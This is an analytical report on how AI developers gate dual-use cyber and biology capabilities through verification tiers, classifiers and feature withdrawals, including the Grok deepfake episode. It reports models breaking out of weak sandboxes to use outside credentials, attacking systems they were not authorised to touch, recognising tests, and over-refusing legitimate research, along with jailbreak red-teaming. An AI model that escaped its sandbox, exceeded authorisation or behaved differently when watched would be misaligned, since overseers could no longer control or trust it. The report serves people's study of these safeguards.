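Suppose a hospital's security engineer and a stranger both ask a model to check whether someone could break into the hospital's booking system. Under trusted access, a developer that has checked the hospital's identity and purpose can give the engineer a full answer while applying its strict safeguards to the stranger.

Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. At the June launch, every request that Fable's classifiers flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. By November, Opus 4.8 answered the blocked cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 answered the biology ones, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

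Mythos users face fewer blocks, but only in the field for which Anthropic approved them. In June Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for its security partners. It planned to offer biologists a version that removed the biology and chemistry blocks but kept the cyber ones, so that a vaccine laboratory getting help with proteins wouldn't also get a hacking tool.

OpenAI relies more on the model's own refusals, which it can make stricter or looser. The company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Dual-use requests are those that could help either a defender or an attacker.

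Some attacks show up only across many requests, so Anthropic also required customers to let it store all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. That is a problem for a bank that has promised its clients that no outside company will keep their data. By November Anthropic was testing a system that monitors records in the customer's own infrastructure, and some customers could continue without any retention until they adopted it.

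### OpenAI's first "High" ratings

OpenAI first applied the safeguards for its "High" level in July 2025, for biology. According to the system card for ChatGPT agent, the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the agent as though it could. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model then judged whether an answer was dangerous.

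*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the company's model scores on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability.

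In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI released under that rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot at the same time. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer refusals on security tasks, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. OpenAI argued that the same skills could greatly speed up finding and fixing flaws, so withholding them from everyone would also weaken the people who defend computer systems.

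### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic was more cautious with its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but didn't release to the public. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* puts the first group at nearly 50.

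Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare, although he had often criticised AI companies' launches.

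Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, which are working methods for using a flaw to break into a system. XBOW, a security company, had ten experts test the model and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had never seen a model pass that simulation.

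OpenAI widened its own programme a week after Anthropic's announcement. It added verification tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained further for security work. It planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios interpreted this as a shift in effort from restricting what OpenAI's models can do towards checking who uses them. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber at the end of April. *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Çelebi, 2026) presents it as following the introduction of Mythos Preview.

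In early June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than fifteen countries, which would have brought Glasswing to roughly 200 members. OpenAI was aiming for a programme many times larger, though most people in it would get a less permissive model than Glasswing's partners had.

### How Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone

When Anthropic started Glasswing, it said it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos to all its users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. In early June it still said the safeguards needed for a general release didn't exist. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

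The two statements, made days apart, are hard to reconcile unless the last tests finished in between or different teams wrote them. But Anthropic did publish results when it launched the model. In its security tests with the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards), and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

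Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

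A thousand hours of testing is little compared with the time attackers could put in. Suppose, for illustration, that people find a universal jailbreak once in every 5,000 hours of trying, on average. A 1,000-hour test would then find nothing about 82% of the time, while 200 people working a 40-hour week would have about an 80% chance of finding one.

Fable 5 was public for three days before the US export controls described earlier led Anthropic to suspend it. Anthropic later examined the bypass that had prompted the controls. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It concluded that the bypass had only let through routine defensive work that the classifiers block out of caution. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted the controls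 lifted. If the conclusion is right, the classifier that Anthropic then trained against the bypass tightened a restriction where the marginal risk was close to zero.

Fable 5's release gave the public everything in the model except its advanced cybersecurity skills. Partners who already had Mythos Preview moved to Mythos 5.

### Researchers who lost the model

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It made the change partly because Mythos 5 had done well at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Biologists complained immediately, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash over the rerouting, which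 affected a model that Anthropic was promoting for drug discovery.

Silicon Canals points out that Fable 5 had to pass the question of what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers all users, including the many who never ask about biology or security. If, hypothetically, 3% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, the figure could still be above 95% while biologists lost the model for nearly all their work. The fallbacks also include harmful requests that Anthropic meant to block, so the fallback rate isn't a false refusal rate.

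The August update to the biology classifier cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. In early testing of Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If every block belonged to one of those two groups, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). That would make security work the larger source of interruptions by the autumn, although biology had drawn much of the criticism in June.

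If Fable 5.1 started from the August classifier and the two cuts in biology compound, Fable 5.2 diverts, very roughly, 9% as many biology requests as Fable did in June (0.15 × 0.60). Blocks also fall when biologists give up on Fable and use something else, even if the classifier doesn't change.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. If so, most of the gain came from a better classifier. As with the August update, outsiders could check this only by comparing how many harmful requests each version stops.

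Defenders who wanted fewer interruptions could also use Opus 5, another Claude model. Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. They allow Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code but still block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, which gave the company a reason to accept looser classifiers.

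### The Blue and Red tiers of Daybreak

By August 2026 OpenAI was offering trusted access through Daybreak, a programme for security teams. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI responded with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (2026). Daybreak Red adds models for finding flaws and testing whether an intruder could exploit them, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Hacker News (2026) names ten companies among the first partners to receive that model, including Cisco, IBM and CrowdStrike.

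The two tiers differ much more than their names suggest. Axios reports the share of advanced security requests that OpenAI's models answered in each tier.

| Access | Who it is for | Advanced security requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak Red | Approved teams that test and research flaws | 95% |

Out of 200 advanced requests, a standard user would get answers to 3, a Blue customer to 4 and a Red customer to 190. A defender who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous therefore gains almost nothing by passing the check for Blue. Blue still helps with work that this measure leaves out, such as investigating a break-in or managing known flaws.

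One of OpenAI's own results fits poorly with that. On a test of turning a web browser flaw into a full exploit, OpenAI found that its general model with Blue access beat the specialist model at the standard length, and that the gap narrowed when both had more time. A model that refused nearly all advanced requests couldn't have come first. Its refusals may depend heavily on the kind of task, or OpenAI may have switched off some safeguards for the test.

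Days before the August expansion, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the unreleased Astra. "Critical" is the level above "High", which none of its earlier models had exceeded. Results from Irregular, an outside firm, suggest that the concern was reasonable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, solved 34 (15%). Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment but wrote the challenges itself.

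OpenAI released Astra in September and kept the restriction. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it didn't make all of Astra's cyber functions equally accessible. At first only a limited number of Daybreak customers had the model, and SiliconANGLE reported that wider access would follow within days. Defenders therefore had the general model only days before others did, which was far too little time to repair much. The protection against misuse of its strongest cyber skills came from the refusals and the tiers.

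### GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2

On 5 November OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. It planned to extend access to the whole Red tier over the following weeks. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", a higher risk level than the "High" it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. The case for releasing it to a trusted group depends on who the users are and how closely OpenAI monitors them.

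ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a test on which Astra with Blue access refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote system, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. In June, TestingCatalog reported a score of 39.5% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber on a test of the same name. OpenAI probably changed the test after that, and the scores from different months don't form a trend.

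In the most relevant safety test, OpenAI put a system within the models' reach that the user hadn't authorised them to attack. Without special instructions, the new GPT-6 Cyber attacked it in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. With OpenAI's safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not attack it in any run.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI included an exercise modelled on the July attack on Hugging Face in the new model's training. The low score may therefore partly reflect practice on similar situations, and it might not hold in unfamiliar ones. The score also measures whether the model exceeds its instructions, but a dishonest customer could give it harmful ones. To guard against this, OpenAI uses identity checks, monitoring and a rule that API requests must come from approved networks. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6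 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that outsiders have verified little of the model's performance so far.

Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Any organisation doing security or biomedical work can now apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June Anthropic had expected to enrol only a small number of biologists, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

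In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox (an isolated test environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials placed outside it in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a strong reason to trust the model with more customers. However, Anthropic cautions that the new model more often identified its situation as a possible test, which makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict.

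The restricted models are also losing their lead over the ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports how many of 1,829 known software flaws its models rediscovered. Mythos 5.1, September's restricted model, found 78.3%. Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with safeguards on, found 81.3% with them off. Anthropic's verification programme accordingly lets security teams apply for versions of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with looser safeguards, as well as for Mythos.

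Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have also been able to run Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs, even if they aren't in the verification programme (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). They get the model's findings but can't send it arbitrary requests. Because the product itself restricts what they can do, Anthropic needs to know less about the person using it. A customer could still scan someone else's code if it had a copy.

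### Why defenders want access first

Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Defenders who find a flaw first can repair it before anyone exploits it, but if both sides get an equally good tool on the same day, attackers may find some flaws first. Giving defenders early access therefore protects people in a way that early access to a voice cloner or an image generator wouldn't.

As an invented example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used program, the volunteers who maintain the program can repair 100 a month, and attackers will have an equally good model in six months. If the volunteers start now, 400 flaws will remain when the attackers get their model, instead of all 1,000. Letting ten more companies scan the program with the new model will not reduce the 400 if the volunteers still repair only 100 flaws a month.

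Anthropic describes a situation close to this. It says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that models find. If so, help for maintainers may protect more people than further approvals would. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays for engineers to check findings and write repairs with the maintainers, and more than 30 projects had joined by June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

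The defensive argument differs from competition because it depends on what attackers can use, not on what customers can buy from a rival. Mythos Preview went to about 50 vetted organisations, so its release did not equip attackers. It gave OpenAI a commercial reason to widen its own programme a week later, but a weaker defensive one, based on the warning that attackers might soon have something similar. A model that anyone could download would be a stronger defensive reason, because attackers could use it too. Some researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

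The two motives would also favour different people. A developer thinking only of defence would start with the maintainers of the most widely used software and with hospitals and water companies, including those that can't pay, while one thinking of sales would start with large security firms. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation fit the defensive motive, since their software runs nearly everywhere. Several of OpenAI's August partners sell security to other companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) warns that the laboratories now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, and so which security companies have an advantage. A small firm that fails a check or waits months for an answer may lose customers to one that got access earlier.

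Need alone can't justify opening these functions to everyone, because the public includes attackers. Accordingly, both companies have expanded the group of approved users several times while keeping their strongest cyber functions away from ordinary accounts.

### Evidence, rivals and the dates

| 2026 | What opened | Who gained access | Rival's last comparable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Nearly 50 partners | GPT-5.3-Codex, two months before |
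| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber and new tiers | Planned for thousands of people and hundreds of teams, the new model for the top tiers only | Mythos Preview, 7 days before |
| Late April | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders | Mythos Preview, about 3 weeks before |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | GPT-5.5-Cyber, about 5 weeks before |
| 10 August | Daybreak Blue and Red | Approved teams | Opus 5, about 2 weeks before |
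| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red customers | Mythos 5.1, 9 weeks before |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that apply and pass the checks | GPT-6 Cyber, 4 days before |

OpenAI's two steps in April look most like competition, because they came soon after Mythos Preview and expanded a two-month-old pilot to a planned membership in the thousands. The evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic is stronger for the timing than for the design, since OpenAI already had a programme to expand and added stricter checks for the more permissive model.

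User demand explains more of the August step. Defenders had complained about refusals, and the step gave paying customers a better product. OpenAI was also about to release a model that it thought might reach "Critical", and if Astra's skills would soon exist elsewhere, letting security teams prepare was a sensible precaution.

The two November releases had better evidence behind them than most of the unlockings in earlier sections. Each company reported a large drop in the behaviour that had caused trouble over the summer, and gave the old model's figure for comparison. Mythos 5.2 came out four days after GPT-6 Cyber, too soon for Anthropic to have built it in response, though Anthropic may have chosen the date with its rival in mind. The two companies were competing for the same customers. That week Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publicly praised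 both models.

Fable 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic had stated a condition in advance without setting a score for it, then published tests that outsiders could evaluate. It also wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even with overly broad safeguards. A company rushed by rivals could have pleased more customers by releasing the model with narrower blocks. Anthropic instead accepted complaints from biologists, and it still limited advanced cyber work and most biology research to approved users after competitors had begun serving many more security teams.

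## When have developers taken a function back after launching or promising it?

Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology block despite complaints from biologists, and loosened it only after retraining the classifier. In other cases, complaints have led developers to remove a function that users already had or were expecting.

| Function | Start | Withdrawal | What users kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of people in Google's Gemini | Early February 2024 | 22 February 2024, after about three weeks | Images without people |
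| Edits of real people's photographs by xAI's Grok | Flood of sexualised images from late December 2025 | 9 and 14 January 2026 | Image tools on X for subscribers, with a ban on edits that undress real people |
| Images based on public Instagram accounts in Meta AI | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026, after three days | The rest of the image generator |
| Erotic conversations in ChatGPT | Promised in October 2025 for December | 26 March 2026, before any launch | The existing restrictions on erotica |

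### Gemini's images of people

Google halted Gemini's image tool weeks after launch. The chatbot had drawn historical figures with the wrong race, and critics including Elon Musk called it "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). House Republicans and the New York Post took up the story, and Platformer expected it to come up at a hearing in Congress (*Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*).

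Raghavan (2024) explained the failure for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce players of only one ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as a picture of a particular historical setting. Over time the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

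Both faults came from measures meant to prevent offence. Google responded by switching off the generation of all images of people, which was quicker than correcting the tuning but also blocked unrelated requests, such as a teacher's request for a drawing of a child reading a book.

Google told Platformer that it would release an improved version "soon", and Raghavan promised "extensive testing" first. Neither statement specified a test or a score. Google also didn't publish how often Gemini had drawn people wrongly or refused harmless requests, so outsiders had no figure to compare with later results. The pause followed embarrassing examples, political criticism, and perhaps unpublished internal measurements.

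### Grok's edited photographs

Grok caused far more serious harm. Users of X, Musk's social network, asked the chatbot to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or sexual positions, and it posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted on X. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted there, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). An AI tool helped to classify them. Of the sampled images, 12,995, or 65%, were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all the images, that is about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

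The 3 million figure counts sexualised images, not victims. The researchers counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. They also didn't look at the requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the figure mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist.

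The estimate for children is based on only about 100 sampled images (23,000 ÷ 4.6 million × 20,000). From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors by the AI tool could matter more, since mistaking an adult for a child in one of every 400 sampled images would add 50 to the sample count. But even if half of the 100 were mistakes, Grok would still have posted more than 10,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

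The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. This supports the overall scale of the CCDH estimate, which also includes men and children and comes to about 273,000 a day.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, after what Nolan (2026) describes as widespread condemnation. Five days later, X announced a technical block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers too. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) reported that, according to several accounts, the block wasn't working yet.

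Governments had begun to act by then, starting with Indonesia and Malaysia. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the UK was considering a ban on X. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that some countries lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures. An AI system wrote the summary, which doesn't specify the measures. If the summary is accurate, regulators set at least some of the conditions for Grok's return to those countries.

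The announcement of 14 January also suggests that legal risk influenced the restriction's design. According to the German broadcaster DW, X applied the block on editing photographs to all users, but blocked newly generated pictures of real people in underwear only where such pictures are illegal. Concern about harm doesn't explain this geographic limit, because a woman depicted in a country without such a law suffers the same humiliation.

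The CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, eight days after the second restriction, so it can't have prompted either restriction. But researchers had already reported that Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and xAI could count the images itself.

### Did charging for the function reduce the harm?

DW reports that xAI limited the tools to subscribers to keep anonymous users from abusing them. This reason is stronger here than it was for web agents, because the users themselves caused the harm on X, and a subscriber who has given X a name and a payment card has more to fear from the police. But a user's subscription doesn't show that the woman in a photograph has consented to its use. Engadget remarked that xAI had merely turned the problem into a paid feature.

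The CCDH data end the day before the change, so they can't measure its effect. Reporters noticed fewer explicit deepfakes from Grok on X, but TechSpot (2026) pointed out that anyone could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app, which doesn't post them publicly. If users moved to the app, fewer images would appear on X even if users made just as many. Victims might be spared public exposure on X, but an abuser could still send the images to a victim's family or colleagues.

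The effect on X itself depends on what share of the images subscribers had been making. If they had made a fifth, a made-up figure, and carried on at the same rate, Grok would still have posted about 55,000 sexualised images a day. The true number could be lower if the loss of anonymity deterred some subscribers, or higher if the most determined abusers bought a subscription.

Five days after introducing the paywall, X extended its ban on undressing people to subscribers, so it evidently didn't think payment was enough. The paywall probably reduced the number of people who could abuse the function on X, but no published measurement shows that the remaining users abused it less.

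### Meta's three days with Instagram photographs

Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. Users could type the name of any adult's public Instagram account into a request, and Meta AI would use that person's photographs to depict them. The feature excluded private accounts and users under 18 but included everyone else unless they switched it off in their settings. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that Meta didn't notify people when someone made an image of them.

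This rule was looser than Sora's because Meta asked for no declaration of consent and supplied the photographs itself. For protection, Meta used filters against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.

The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA demanded documented consent, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was considering its next steps. On 10 July, about 77 hours after publishing the announcement, Meta updated it to say that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

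Nobody published a count of harmful images, and three days would have allowed little time to make one. But the objection didn't depend on a count, because a person who never agreed to appear in strangers' pictures can object even to a flattering one. Addressing this objection would require a different rule on consent, not a more accurate filter against sexual images.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) says only that the feature is gone. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes AI Image Generation Feature That Used Public Instagram Posts* (2026) quotes another statement, in which Meta blamed confusion among users and said it had removed the feature "while we take time to listen to feedback and evaluate the approach". This wording leaves room for a return, though Meta gave no date or conditions. Arora's *Meta removes controversial AI image feature from Instagram days after launch* (2026) reports that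 Meta also removed the setting people had used to opt out.

The rest of Muse Image stayed available, including its ability to blend several photographs. A user can probably still save a stranger's public picture and upload it, unless Meta's filters recognise that it shows someone else. This takes longer than using the withdrawn function, and Meta no longer fetches the photographs itself.

### The adult mode that OpenAI never released

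Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. Futurism quoted him as saying that OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions because it had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. xAI had openly offered adult conversations since July.

Objections came within days. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Mark Cuban expected the plan to "backfire hard" because parents wouldn't trust OpenAI's age filters. The US Federal Trade Commission was already examining how chatbots treat minors, and families of teenagers who had died by suicide were suing OpenAI.

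OpenAI's plan depended heavily on telling adults from children. In January 2026 it began using a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on how old the account is, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they have stated. Accounts that seem to belong to a minor lose access to sexual role play, among other content. OpenAI published no error rate for the model, but adults wrongly classified as minors can regain access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

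OpenAI's system for telling minors from adults had at some point taken minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a figure that The Wall Street Journal obtained and Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would treat roughly 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The Next Web (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% and treats it as covering all users, so the two figures may measure different things.

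The same error rate can sound much better when it is reported as a share of the people admitted. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, and a system missed 12% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults (the 100 and the 5% are invented), it would admit 855 adults and 12 minors. OpenAI could truthfully report that 98.6% of the people it admitted were adults, while a parent could object that about one child in eight got through.

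OpenAI could make its age-prediction system stricter, which would catch more minors but also ask more adults for a selfie. That seems a small burden compared with the false refusals in biology, though some adults would be reluctant to share a picture of their face. OpenAI could also have required proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica. A teenager would then have to fool an identity check, whereas to fool the prediction model they only have to use ChatGPT as adults do. Altman's word "verified" suggests such a check, but The Next Web describes a plan that relied on prediction.

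The other main objection came from OpenAI's own council on wellbeing and AI, whose eight experts unanimously warned that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member feared a "sexy suicide coach". Better age checks wouldn't have answered this objection, because the danger also applies to adults.

OpenAI had already limited its planned "adult mode" to text, with no explicit images, audio or video. In early March it postponed the launch again to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. On 26 March it put the project on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding anything, as Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reports,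 citing the Financial Times.

The two explanations, a few weeks apart, are compatible, but only the second is about safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports further reasons that OpenAI didn't give itself. Staff doubted that the product suited the company's mission, and investors saw too little reward for the risk. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) adds that OpenAI had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content.

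In October, Altman presented the mental health problems as largely solved. By March, OpenAI was treating the effects of erotic chat as an open question. It published no evidence for either position, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something new or only become more cautious. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

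OpenAI kept the age prediction system, which it had also meant to use to relax rules for adults, and now uses it mainly to enforce rules for minors. In August it began automatically enrolling young users in a stricter ChatGPT for Teens, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Prediction errors still matter, since a teenager mistaken for an adult doesn't get the stricter mode by default. Child-safety groups asked for evidence that the safeguards work, and critics noted that OpenAI had published no error rates, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*.

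### Harm, publicity and the cost of stopping

Only Grok's restriction followed harm that outsiders had begun to measure. Google and Meta reacted to criticism within weeks or days, and neither published figures on what had gone wrong. The press published OpenAI's internal figures on age prediction, but the company's advisers worried mainly about something nobody had measured.

Developers didn't act faster when the harm was more severe. Meta took three days to remove a feature with no documented victims, while xAI took 11 days from the start of the CCDH's count to impose a paywall, and 16 to announce a block that covered everyone. Meta's critics were powerful, and it could meet their demand by deleting one option. OpenAI took 16 days to stop Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr., also after an objection from people the press would listen to. An ordinary woman whose photograph Grok had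 altered had less influence on her own, although governments eventually acted on behalf of many such women.

These cases also give a distorted picture of how often developers take functions back, because journalists notice withdrawals that follow a scandal. A developer that quietly tightens a classifier after finding misuse may get no coverage, even though it acted on better evidence. Scandals don't always lead to withdrawal either. ElevenLabs kept selling voice cloning after the fake Biden calls and pointed to its screening and its list of blocked voices.

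Of the three companies, Google most clearly put itself at a competitive disadvantage. ChatGPT could still generate images of people after Gemini stopped, so a customer who wanted a birthday card with a grandmother on it had a reason to switch. But leaving the function on would also have lost Google customers and political goodwill, so the pause may have done it less harm. Meta's rivals would have struggled to copy the feature it gave up, because they don't own Instagram, so Meta could drop it without falling behind. xAI lost less than Google or Meta at first, because its first restriction gave people a reason to subscribe.

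Investors thought the market for an adult mode wasn't worth the risk, so OpenAI's decision to leave it to xAI doesn't look like a sacrifice for safety. CSET's *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), which summarises an Axios article, describes the decision as part of a shift towards business tools as competition intensified. OpenAI closed Sora in the same week. Competition probably helped to keep the adult mode closed, because a company struggling to stay ahead in its main business had less time for a risky product.

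## Does holding a function back still help when rivals offer it?

When OpenAI shelved its adult mode, adults who wanted erotic conversations could still have them with Grok. Rivals also sell voice cloning, image tools with fewer restrictions, and cyber capabilities. A restriction reduces harm only if some of the people it stops from misusing a function give up or do less damage with another tool. That can happen even when rivals offer the same function, but a restriction helps much more against casual misuse than against determined criminals.

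### The marginal-risk argument

Suppose a company blocks photo edits that 1,000 of its users would use to humiliate people they know. If all 1,000 switch to a rival's equally good tool, the block prevents no harm, and it still frustrates everyone whose harmless edit it stops by mistake. On this argument, a developer should judge a function by its marginal risk, which is the harm its release would add to what rivals' tools would allow anyway.

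The result depends on how many users switch and how much harm they do with the rival's tool.

| Invented example | Users who switch | Harm each does with the rival's tool, compared with the blocked one | Harm the block prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches to an equal tool | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Most switch to an equal tool | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| Fewer switch, to a weaker tool | 40% | 75% | 70% |

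In the last row, 600 people give up. The other 400 each do a quarter less harm, which is equivalent to another 100 people giving up.

OpenAI pointed to a rival model when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025. It first trained them to be as capable in biology as it could, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Another open-weight model already performed at or near the same level, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what the best models could do. Developers who point to rivals when they open a voice or image function rarely publish a comparison of their own model with the alternatives.

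### Who would go elsewhere?

A fraudster who copies voices for a living will readily pay a start-up a few dollars for a clone. A schoolboy angry with a classmate might type a cruel request into an app already on his phone, but he may not look for specialised software, install it and learn it. A mass-market product reaches many people like him.

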